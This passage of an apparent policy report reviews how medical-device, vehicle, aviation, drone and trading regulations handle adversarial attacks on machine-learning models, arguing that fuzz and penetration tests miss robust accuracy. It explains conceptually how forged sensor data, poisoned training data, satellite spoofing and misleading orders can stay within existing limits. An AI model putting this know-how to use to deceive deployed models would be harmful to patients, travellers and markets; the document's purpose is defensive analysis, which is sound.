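ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. ISO's *Medical devices*, an August 2025 draft of guidance on applying the standard to machine learning, describes the steps for managing risk. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the risk from each and compares that risk with limits it chose in advance. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer has to consider a safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, then warnings and training. It checks that these controls work, weighs the remaining risk against the medical benefit and keeps collecting information once the device is in use.

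One hazard for an insulin controller is a falsely high glucose reading. A built-in limit on total insulin over several hours would make the design safer. An alarm driven by a second sensor would be a protective measure, and advice to confirm odd readings with a finger-prick test would be a warning.

The probability of an attack is hard to estimate. Complaints and returned devices show how often a sensor fails, but past data are a poor guide to how often someone will attack one. Where a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability, ISO advises judging the risk by severity alone. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends a separate security assessment based on exploitability, meaning how readily someone could use a weakness. Under either approach, a manufacturer cannot dismiss a potentially fatal attack because nobody has recorded one. It could still argue that the attack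 would be too difficult to carry out, and experiments on physical sensors are relevant to that claim.

Two further standards cover the software. IEC 62304 sets out how to plan, build, test and maintain it, with stricter requirements where a failure could cause serious injury or death. IEC 81001-5-1 adds security tasks, such as threat modelling, at each stage. Both govern the engineering process and do not set performance requirements for a trained network.

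The FDA then reviews the device. High-risk devices generally need premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. Most AI devices, including Omnipod 5, take an easier route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

Some device rules already set exact numbers for accuracy on genuine signals or for the strength of a disturbance. Under a US regulation, more than 87% of readings from a glucose sensor that feeds an insulin controller must be within 20% of the patient's actual blood glucose, demonstrated with 95% statistical confidence. The electromagnetic standard IEC 60601-1-2 requires devices for home use to be tested for safe operation in radio fields of 10 volts per metre. That test uses a standard waveform, but in 2013 researchers deceived implantable heart devices with a signal shaped to resemble a heartbeat.

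### The duties of a "cyber device"

Congress added section 524B to the US device law in December 2022, and it has applied to new submissions since 29 March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to a cyberattack. The FDA considers a device able to connect to the internet if it has Bluetooth, a USB port or a magnetic link used to program an implant, even if the manufacturer did not intend the device to go online.

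The manufacturer of a cyber device has to:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a way to disclose them;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and issue patches on a regular schedule, or as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- list the device's software components, including open-source and off-the-shelf ones.

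Failure to meet the second duty is a prohibited act under the device law. The FDA's guidance on how to comply is not binding. The agency reissued it on 3 February 2026, using a procedure meant for minor changes and clarifications, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026). The revision was meant to match the guidance to a new quality-system rule, which had taken effect the day before and incorporates the international standard ISO 13485.

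The guidance recommends assuming that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay messages. It cites the link between a glucose monitor and an insulin pump as an example of where a device must verify who sent the data. It also warns against relying on a cyclic redundancy check, which detects accidental transmission errors but does not protect against a deliberate attacker.

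An attacker who can rewrite messages can replace a reading with any value, so the perturbation budget is effectively unlimited. The FDA addresses this by having the pump reject the forged message rather than having the model tolerate it. Proper authentication would block the Bluetooth attack on glucose readings that Elnawawy and colleagues describe, but it would not block interference that enters through an electrode's wires.

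The FDA also wants manufacturers to analyse how one attack could harm many patients, for example by restarting every bedside monitor on a network. That analysis could usefully include a universal perturbation, since copies of a device often run the same model.

One FDA provision is a poor fit for neural networks. When a manufacturer modifies a device and must resubmit it, the agency asks for less security documentation if the change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity. Its examples include an algorithm change that leaves the software's structure and connections unaltered. Retraining a network could fit that description, yet it can greatly change how the network responds to an attack. At CERN, further training alone made a network much more robust. Retraining for another purpose might make one less robust without anyone noticing.

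### The FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices

The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) names model evasion as a threat and warns that an attacker could also degrade a model's performance by shifting its input data slightly over time.

The draft asks manufacturers to explain why their security tests suit the model's risks and sets fuzz testing and penetration testing as the minimum. It suggests countering evasion with adversarial training and strict checks that inputs follow expected patterns. These checks would catch an impossible heart rate but not a plausible false one. The draft also asks how the manufacturer has handled any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs from adversarial training, which is sensible because measured losses vary widely.

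The draft's advice on time series, in its section on performance, is that devices that monitor such data and require periodic recalibration may need a stability study and a change-tracking study. For example, a wristband that estimates blood pressure from the pulse may need calibration against an arm cuff. A stability study could check whether the estimate still matches the cuff weeks later, and a change-tracking study could check whether it follows the rise in blood pressure when the wearer exercises.

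Both studies use genuine signals, so neither measures resistance to attack. Change tracking can conflict with robustness, because a model that follows a real rise in blood pressure will also tend to follow a convincing false one. A manufacturer that adds a defence should repeat the change-tracking study to check whether the device has become slow to register real changes.

Slow manipulation is also hard to catch after sale. The FDA describes monitoring plans that look for shifts in input data, but it generally does not require them for 510(k) devices. A manufacturer with a plan may still misread the results. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from a forum of national device regulators, warns that people may mistake the effects of poisoned data for natural drift. A manufacturer that responded by retraining on recent readings could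 build the attacker's data into the next model.

The FDA has not finished the guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the agency listed completing it among its top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The final version will still contain recommendations, not legal duties, so manufacturers will be able to use another approach if it satisfies the law.

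### Why the minimum tests do not measure robust accuracy

Fuzz and penetration tests look for different failures from a test of robust accuracy:

| Test | What the tester sends | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzz test | Malformed or unexpected data | A crash, a freeze or other unsafe behaviour | A list of software faults |
| Penetration test | Whatever might get past the device's security | Access or control that the tester should not have | A list of exploitable weaknesses |
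| Robust accuracy test | Valid signals, altered within a budget to mislead the model | A wrong output | A percentage |

The FDA's 2026 guidance lists "robustness" among its tests under malformed and unexpected inputs. A fuzz test of an insulin pump might, for example, send letters in place of a glucose value, a negative reading or a message a thousand times too long. The pump passes if it rejects the data and keeps working. An adversarial ECG has the right format, length and voltage range, so the software processes it normally but gives a wrong diagnosis.

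A fuzz test could also add random noise to valid signals, but it would be very unlikely to find the harmful direction. In the linear model of a 5,000-sample ECG with equal weights, suppose the score must move by 10ε to change the label. An attacker who shifts every sample by ε in the right direction can move the score by 70.7ε, about seven times as far as needed. A fuzzer that randomly adds or subtracts ε at each sample would succeed about once in 10²³ attempts, which would take billions of years at a million attempts a second.

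More sophisticated fuzzers look for inputs that make a program run new sections of code. This works well for finding faults in the software that decodes messages, but it gives little guidance inside a neural network, which typically runs the same multiplications and additions for every input.

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into the device. They might take over the Bluetooth link and send false glucose readings, and the manufacturer would then fix the authentication. The testers would not have measured how far a small false change in the readings moves the model's forecast. They could add a gradient attack on the model if their instructions allowed it, but the draft does not call for one.

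The draft also does not specify a perturbation budget or what the attacker knows, and it does not require an attack designed for the device's own defence. It sets no minimum robust accuracy and no limit on the dose error an attack may cause. Suppose one manufacturer attacks its heart monitor with a single-step method at 0.01 mV and reports 88% robust accuracy, while another uses a tailored attack at 0.1 mV and reports 40%. The second monitor might be more robust, but a reviewer could not tell from these figures, and the draft gives no basis for failing either.

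A single pass threshold for adversarial tests could not suit every product, since the draft covers devices as different as heart monitors and software that reads medical images. For clinical studies, the FDA asks each manufacturer to set its criteria for success and failure in advance and justify them clinically. It could ask the same for adversarial tests. It could also set thresholds for a single type of device, as it already does for the accuracy of glucose sensors.

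### CR515 and ISO/TS 24971-2

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US organisation that writes device standards, gives more specific advice in *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (CR515, 2025). The report covers threats that arise while a manufacturer collects data and designs, deploys and maintains a model.

*FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, counts 15 types of threat in CR515. They include poisoning, evasion, attacks that extract private training data from a model, and compromised software from suppliers. Another type is an output integrity attack, in which somebody manipulates the model's prediction. A more robust model would not prevent an attacker from changing a prediction of "atrial fibrillation" to "normal" on its way to the screen.

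The FDA added CR515 to its list of recognised standards, effective 19 February 2026. Manufacturers can now declare in a submission that they have followed the report, but they do not have to. Arnett, chief editor of the trade magazine *24×7*, quotes the compliance adviser Eric Henry as saying he has seen FDA reviewers copy text from supposedly optional standards into letters listing a submission's deficiencies.

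AAMI issued CR515 as a consensus report, a faster format than a full standard, because the subject was urgent. Henry told Arnett that this format has a lower bar for approval, and that CR515 does not make clear how its advice fits into established software processes. Henry calls it a list of considerations. If that is right, a declaration of conformity would show that the manufacturer had considered evasion, but not that its model had passed a test.

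Hogan Lovells reports "a dramatic increase" in the FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI devices since the draft guidance and CR515 appeared, including questions about products with only a USB port. The law firm bases this on its own practice and gives no figures, and clients with difficult submissions may be more likely to hire it. Its examples of what the FDA asks about include data management, poisoning and access to personal data, but not evasion, so the increase does not show that reviewers are asking for robust accuracy.

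In June, ISO (2026) published the final guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, ISO/TS 24971-2. It does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. This exclusion could cause confusion over time-series foundation models, because some generate a forecast one piece at a time, much as a language model generates text.

In the last draft before publication, ISO (2026) stated that the document adds no requirements to ISO 14971. But it advised manufacturers to set acceptance criteria, the results that a test must reach for the device to pass, at the start of development, because test results could otherwise influence the criteria. The same applies to robust accuracy, because a manufacturer that has already seen its model score 60% under attack will be tempted to set the criterion at 55%.

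The August 2025 draft suggested data-entry fields that accept only realistic values, and a way to revert a device to an earlier version of its model. Reverting would help after a poisoned update if the manufacturer knew which version was clean.

### The European rules

In the EU, Regulation 2017/745 governs most medical devices. For all but the lowest-risk products, the manufacturer's evidence is checked by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. The highest risk class includes closed-loop systems that measure a patient's condition and largely determine the treatment. An automated insulin system may therefore face closer scrutiny in the EU than under the American 510(k) route.

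The regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art and to manage its risks, including those to information security. They must also protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them working as intended. The European version of ISO 14971 is a harmonised standard, so manufacturers who follow it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. The EU AI Act adds a separate robustness requirement for many AI devices.

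The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national regulators, published *Guidance on Cybersecurity for medical devices* in 2019. For security testing, it suggests checks of security features, fuzz testing, vulnerability scanning and penetration testing. As with the FDA's draft, a manufacturer could do all of this without measuring robust accuracy.

The duty to prevent unauthorised access does not clearly cover a person who disturbs a sensor from outside, because that person never accesses the device's software. Another part of the regulation comes closer by requiring manufacturers to reduce risks from reasonably foreseeable external influences, including electromagnetic effects and radio interference. The published experiments on heart devices give a notified body grounds to ask whether deliberate interference is foreseeable. The manufacturer would still have to propose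 the signal, its strength and the largest acceptable error.

Once a device is on sale, European manufacturers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if a patient has died. They must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. These trend reports might expose an attack that causes many small misreadings, even if nobody recognised any single misreading as deliberate.

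## Assurance rules for road vehicles, aircraft and drones

New rules for driverless vehicles also rely heavily on the assurance case, which engineers in this sector usually call a safety case and set out as claims, arguments and evidence. An invented example for a driverless taxi might read:

- Claim: the taxi stays on the road if somebody nearby transmits false satellite signals for up to two minutes.
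- Argument: the software compares the satellite position with its lidar and map, and stops the taxi if they disagree. Until it stops, the error in its estimated position stays below the 90 centimetres that would take it off a local road.
- Evidence: testers who knew the software ran 3,000 simulated attacks and repeated 50 of them with a real transmitter in a shielded hall. The error never reached 90 centimetres.

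If the simulated trials were independent, 3,000 without a failure would give 95% confidence that attacks of this kind succeed less than about 0.1% of the time (3 divided by 3,000). A reviewer would then look for conditions that invalidate this estimate, such as the take-over effect that Shen and colleagues found, in which noisy measurements can make the software reject correct lidar positions. The trials would have to include periods of noisy measurements.

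The example includes a threat model, a limit on the attack, testers who know the defence, and an acceptance criterion. No public vehicle or aviation rule covered here requires all four for sensor attacks, partly because the car industry divides the subject among several standards.

### Faults, performance limits and intruders

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction, such as a radar with a failed circuit. A radar that accurately measures a false echo has not malfunctioned, so the standard does not cover the resulting hazard. Engineers grade each hazard the standard covers from A to D according to how badly it could hurt people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could cause harm, and how easily the driver could avoid that harm.

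ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, for example when low sun hides a pedestrian from a camera that works as designed. Engineers look for such "triggering conditions" and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A neural network's sensitivity to small input changes is a weakness that can cause harm in this way. But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. It therefore covers a stop sign partly hidden by ivy, but not one altered with stickers computed to mislead the network.

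Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, engineers list what needs protection, work out possible attacks, and rate the damage and feasibility of each. Feasibility can depend on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attacker would need. UN Regulation 155 makes similar work a condition of approval in the countries that apply it. An authority first certifies the manufacturer's system for managing cybersecurity, then approves each type of vehicle. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434.

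Regulation 155 covers some deliberate manipulation of sensor input. Its annex of threats includes spoofed messages, such as those in satellite navigation, and manipulation of the data a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. In 2023 the UN's vehicle forum voted 35 to 0 to improve the explanations and examples for spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a website that tracks vehicle rules.

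The countermeasures in the annex fit these threats less well. To counter spoofed messages, the vehicle has to verify that the messages it receives are authentic, which standard civilian GPS does not allow. Europe's Galileo system has offered authenticated navigation data since 2025, although an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them. For physical manipulation, including manipulation of sensor information, the annex prescribes measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access. As with the EU's medical rules, these do not clearly cover interference from outside. If a listed measure is insufficient, the regulation still requires manufacturers to find another. The manufacturer proposes the measure and a way to prove that it works, and the authority decides whether to accept them.

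Two more documents address AI and autonomy directly. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers unsafe behaviour caused by faults or by "output insufficiencies", meaning inadequate outputs from an AI component. It describes properties that can support a safety claim but, according to ISO, does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. In February 2026, ISO moved the document to its stage for publications due for revision. UL 4600, an American standard, sets out what the safety case for an autonomous product should address, including a security plan.

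The table lists the tests and limits in each text.

| Text | Relevant tests or limits | Budget or pass mark for adversarial input | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hardware failure targets, below 10⁻⁸ per hour for the strictest grade | None | For sale |
| ISO 21448 | Acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets | None, since attacks are outside its scope | For sale |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Vulnerability scans, fuzz tests and penetration tests | None | For sale |
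| UN Regulation 155 | "Appropriate and sufficient testing" of security measures | None | Public |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A clause on metrics and thresholds, in a 2024 draft | Not public | For sale |
| UL 4600 | Independent assessment of the safety case | None | Free to read online |

### Between the safety file and the security file

A car's safety and security teams can both complete their files without anyone finding out whether the car would brake in time if its radar were deceived. Suppose somebody fixes a metamaterial tag to a parked trailer, and an approaching car's radar measures half the true closing speed. The safety team's fault analysis doesn't cover this, because the radar is working. The team's analysis of performance limits might cover odd reflections from a metal bridge, but not deliberate ones. The security team traces data through the car's networks and finds that every message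 came from the genuine radar.

As with medical devices, the safety team rates risk by probability and the security team by how feasible an attack is. A pattern that fools a camera might never arise by chance in ten million hours of driving, but could appear every day at one junction because somebody put it there. The security team can estimate how easily a person could print the pattern, but to rate the damage it needs to know how the perception model and the brakes would respond. The safety team usually runs those tests.

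The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain communication between functional safety and cybersecurity, which allows a shared entry in their files but does not require one. A useful entry would start with the attacker's equipment, trace the altered signal through the model to the vehicle's path, and name the person responsible. Some tests could serve both files. If engineers feed the car half the true closing speed and measure its stopping distance, the result applies whether a tag, a bridge or a failing circuit caused the error.

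### Automated driving rules in late 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving systems (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). The rules come in two closely related texts because countries approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

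Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The texts require a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after sale, and virtual, track and road tests. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the texts rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs' page *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the global regulation prescribes no single performance metric.

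The UN texts require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and this general benchmark could nevertheless cover some attacks. Such a driver would still recognise a stop sign with a few stickers on it and would not leave the road because of a false satellite position. A car that failed in either case would arguably fall below the benchmark, but this would affect approval only if somebody tested for it. According to draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the scenarios for an authority's confirmatory tests depend on the driving feature, its operating conditions and the scenarios in the safety case. If the manufacturer has left attacks out of its safety case, the authority may have little reason to test them.

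Monitoring after sale could have a similar gap. A proposal on GlobalAutoRegs' page *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would make any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit (an onboard computer) a reportable incident. It would also delete an example about manipulating the driving system's control channel. A misleading radar reflection does not obviously threaten a computer, so a manufacturer might not report it as a cybersecurity incident.

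A second phase could close these gaps, with proposals due by January 2029. GlobalAutoRegs lists several ideas under discussion. The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system that would cover data, training, testing and monitoring but avoid product-specific AI test procedures. This would let manufacturers update models without repeated approvals, but it would not by itself produce comparable robustness results. Japan wants to examine end-to-end systems, in which one model does everything from perception to driving decisions. These could be harder to test against attacks because there may be no separate track or prediction for testers to inspect.

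The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The original text suggests an indicative acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. This figure is unusually concrete for a safety case, but applying it requires an estimate of how often attacks will occur, and a manufacturer that assumed none could leave deaths from attacks out of the total.

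China has gone further towards mandatory testing. On 30 July 2026 it published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for vehicles that drive themselves under some or most conditions (SESEC, *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*). The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers have to run simulation, field and road tests (Xinhua, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). China's representative told a UN meeting in January that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions an adversarial test, but the standard's detailed test clauses could contain one.

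Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its safety benchmark. The government plans to implement the full system in the second half of 2027, so the detailed requirements are not yet final.

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, has begun work on one, according to its notice *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), scheduled for publication on 31 July 2026. It is also updating its voluntary guidance. The 15 possible chapters that NHTSA presented to the UN group in October include safety cases and testing methods, but none has cybersecurity in its title.

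Congress is considering whether to require manufacturers by law to write a safety case. The House bill reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would require "claims, supported by arguments and evidence" and a description of the manufacturer's own acceptance criteria. The manufacturer would also need a plan for cyberattacks, unauthorised intrusions and "false vehicle control commands", such as an instruction to brake. The bill does not name false sensor readings that cause the car's own software to brake, though a regulator could perhaps treat these as a cyberattack. According to Bill Sponsor, a subcommittee forwarded the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February. A separate transport bill with a framework for driverless commercial vehicles passed a House committee in May by 62 votes to 2, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

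### What developers publish

Because these rules leave so much to the safety case, developers' own cases could show whether anyone tests for malicious sensor input. Aurora, an American company that runs driverless trucks, has published the framework of its case. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it. Two concern ordinary driving and faults, and a third, "resilient", concerns reasonably foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. Deliberate interference fits most naturally under this third claim.

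The framework therefore allows for evidence about attacks on sensors, but Aurora does not publish any. Outsiders cannot tell which signals its engineers falsified, how much they altered them or what result would have delayed a launch.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says in its public safety report that its cars determine their position by matching live sensor data to a stored map instead of relying on GPS. This should make satellite spoofing harder, but how much harder depends on how the software weighs the sources when they conflict, as the tests on Apollo showed. The report gives no limit on position error under attack and no success rates for attacks on cameras, radar or lidar.

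Companies have a reason to withhold such details because a published list of failed tests would help attackers. A regulator or independent assessor could see the results in confidence and publish only the threat model and whether the vehicle passed.

### Design assurance and learned models in aircraft

Aviation sets stricter numerical targets than the car industry. Engineers classify each possible failure by its worst effect. The class determines how rare the failure must be and the software's design assurance level, which is how rigorously the software must be developed. The table gives typical targets for large aeroplanes and the number of objectives in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software.

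| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Below 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | Below 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major | Below 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor | Below 10⁻³ | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | None | 0 |

The rates apply to failures of a whole system, because nobody can measure the failure rate of software so precisely. For software, the objectives require engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to show that tests have run that code. This suits software that people write line by line, but a neural network's behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement. As with fuzz testing, running all of the network's code may not reveal the inputs that mislead it.

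The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed a separate approach, which it calls learning assurance. Its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. More autonomous systems, such as a drone that flies without supervision, would fall in Level 3.

The paper treats robustness and security as separate objectives. A developer should verify that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions, and should identify security risks specific to machine learning, choose countermeasures and verify that they work. Together, these objectives could support a proper adversarial test, but the paper sets no common perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy.

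EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried out mathematical proof on a time-series model in their 2023 report on formal methods, known as ForMuLA. The model was a neural network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing from a window of sensor data. Among other properties, they checked whether small changes to the inputs could move the estimate by more than a permitted amount. They wanted to show stable behaviour, not resistance to an attacker, but the same proof would cover an attacker who kept changes to the inputs within the same small range.

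EASA is now turning its guidance into rules, partly in response to the EU AI Act. The first step is its proposal NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA expects these specifications to maintain the current level of safety. The public consultation ran for three months and covered crewed and uncrewed aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

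A joint industry committee of SAE International and the European body EUROCAE is writing a more detailed standard, called both ARP6983 and ED-324, for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, so it does not yet provide a settled test or acceptance criterion.

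The committee is also writing a separate report on information security for AI in aviation, with the same target date. Another report, due in June 2027, will examine what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. Developers who use the main standard may therefore have to combine several documents to address an attack on a learned controller. As with cars, the safety analysis and the security analysis could both miss an attack.

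### False satellite signals in aircraft and drones

Aviation security rules differ from those for cars in which attacks they cover. European certification requirements for large aeroplanes require protection against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could affect safety. The usual definition of this term includes forged data but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. A counterfeit satellite signal could reasonably count as forged data, so the requirement may cover spoofing but not jamming.

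Receiver standards cover part of the remaining risk. They specify how much radio interference an aircraft's satellite receiver must tolerate, which is the nearest equivalent in aviation to a perturbation budget. Receivers also check whether the satellites' measurements agree. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and clock error, so a fifth lets it detect that one measurement is wrong. This check can catch a faulty satellite, but a spoofer who imitates all the satellites consistently can pass it and give the aircraft a false position.

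Other measures are meant for times when satellite navigation fails. A 2018 EU regulation requires air traffic service providers to be able to keep operating by other means if satellite navigation becomes unavailable. EASA also issues a non-binding safety bulletin that advises airlines on training crews to recognise jamming and spoofing. These measures depend on a crew or controller having other means of navigation, so they offer less protection to a small drone.

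Operators of many riskier drone flights in Europe use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It combines the risk to people on the ground with the risk of a collision in the air to decide how much evidence the operator needs. One objective is that external services, which can include satellite navigation, are adequate for the flight. The 2019 edition excludes most security matters but includes those tied to airworthiness, such as protection against unlawful electromagnetic interference.

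SORA grades the "robustness" of each safety measure as low, medium or high. The grade reflects how much safety the measure provides and how strong the proof is, so a high grade does not mean that anyone has tested the drone's software against attacks. An operator could satisfy the objective on external services with evidence that satellite coverage along the route is normally reliable. That evidence would not show what the drone does when a false signal arrives at full strength and leads it slowly off course.

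## Assurance rules for algorithmic trading

A trading firm can launch a new model without a regulator's approval, whereas a new type of car or aircraft needs approval before anyone can sell it. Under EU rules, a person designated by the firm's senior management authorises the launch. Regulators focus on limiting the damage any algorithm can do, whatever the cause, and on punishing people who deceive the market.

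The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*. It applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. According to *Market Access Rule*, a guide from FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, the rule aims to stop brokers from endangering their own finances, other traders or the financial system. It covers shares, options and other securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates stock-index futures, which were involved in the 2010 flash crash.

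Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, requires resilient trading systems with suitable limits. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* sets out the detailed requirements, and the UK kept that regulation when it left the EU.

### Limits on orders and the kill function

Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker to reject orders that exceed appropriate price or size limits or appear to be duplicates. The broker must also reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The broker sets these limits and thresholds and cannot hand control of the financial checks to a customer. The rule was in force when Knight Capital's software failed in 2012, and the SEC later fined the firm $12 million for breaking it.

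The EU regulation lists five controls that act before an order reaches the exchange:

- a price collar, which blocks orders outside a set price range;
- a maximum order value;
- a maximum order volume, such as a number of shares;
- a limit on how many messages the firm sends to place, change or cancel orders;
- a throttle, which disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee re-enables it.

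The firm must also set market and credit risk limits based partly on its capital.

Limits are less useful if traders can ignore them. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order worth $444 billion, and was able to dismiss the warnings without reading them all. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices fell sharply, especially in the Nordic countries.

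The EU's markets regulator reviewed firms' controls after that crash. Its resulting briefing, ESMA (2026), distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn that an order is approaching a limit. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones. It also expects firms to check the running total when an algorithm splits a large order into small ones, because each small order could be within the limit even if the total exceeds it.

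If these controls fail, the firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange at once, though this does not reverse completed trades. The regulation calls this ability "kill functionality". To cancel only some orders, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client sent each one.

The rules also require both the trader in charge and an independent risk team to monitor live trading, with alerts within five seconds of an event. They look for disorderly trading, such as a burst of unexpected orders, but a deceived model may not trade in a disorderly way.

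### Testing and the annual review

Before launching or substantially updating an algorithm that executes orders, an EU firm must test that it does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorder, and that it still works in stressed markets. The firm must run these tests in an environment separate from live trading. It also tests whether the algorithm communicates properly with the exchange and can process the exchange's data feed. Before the algorithm goes live, the firm sets limits on the number of securities, orders, positions and exchanges.

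The firm also stress-tests its systems once a year. It runs one test at twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months, and another at twice its highest trading volume in that period. These tests show whether the computers can handle heavy traffic, but are little help in detecting a model that misreads a few orders.

The stress tests are part of an annual self-assessment. The firm's risk managers write a validation report, the internal auditors, if there are any, check it, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. In the United States, the broker reviews its controls each year, and the chief executive certifies that they comply with Rule 15c3-5.

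Article 17 of MiFID II lets a national authority request details of a firm's algorithms, limits and tests at any time. The authority could therefore already ask whether those tests included misleading orders.

ESMA advises firms to consider retesting after they retrain a model or replace a data feed, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change. This approach suits neural networks better than the FDA's lighter documentation for some modified medical devices.

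### Circuit breakers

Exchanges also have their own controls. US stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. Individual stocks have price bands, typically 5% above and below the recent average price for large companies. If a stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. In the EU, MiFID II requires exchanges to be able to halt trading after a sharp price move, but largely lets them set the thresholds.

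Circuit breakers give people time to check whether news is true, but only after a large price move. The false report of explosions at the White House in 2013 cut the S&P 500 by about 1%, a seventh of the fall needed for the first market-wide halt. An attacker who gains a few cents a share would not trigger any of these circuit breakers.

### A loss inside every limit

In a hypothetical example, a model buys and resells 500 shares of a $50 stock 400 times a day. A rival places misleading orders that lead the model to buy slightly too high and sell slightly too low, at an average cost of three cents a share each time it buys and resells. This costs the firm $6,000 a day (400 × 500 × $0.03).

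| Control | Limit | The deceived model |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 2% of the last price | Within 0.1% |
| Order value | $50,000 | About $25,000 |
| Order volume | 1,000 shares | 500 shares |
| Messages | 100 per second | About two per minute |
| Executions before the throttle acts | 1,000 per day | 800 per day |
| Position | 5,000 shares | 500 shares |
| Daily loss | $50,000 | $6,000 from the deception |

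Neither Rule 15c3-5 nor the EU regulation specifically names a daily loss limit, but a careful firm would have one. Every order passes even with that limit, and the deception costs $1.5 million over 250 trading days.

The firm may not notice for some time. If the strategy normally earns $8,000 a day, it still earns $2,000 under attack. If its daily results have a standard deviation of $10,000, the firm would need about 11 days of results for the drop in the average to reach two standard errors, a common sign that the drop is more than chance. By then the firm would have lost about $66,000 to the deception, and it might still blame a change in the market.

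### Model risk in banks

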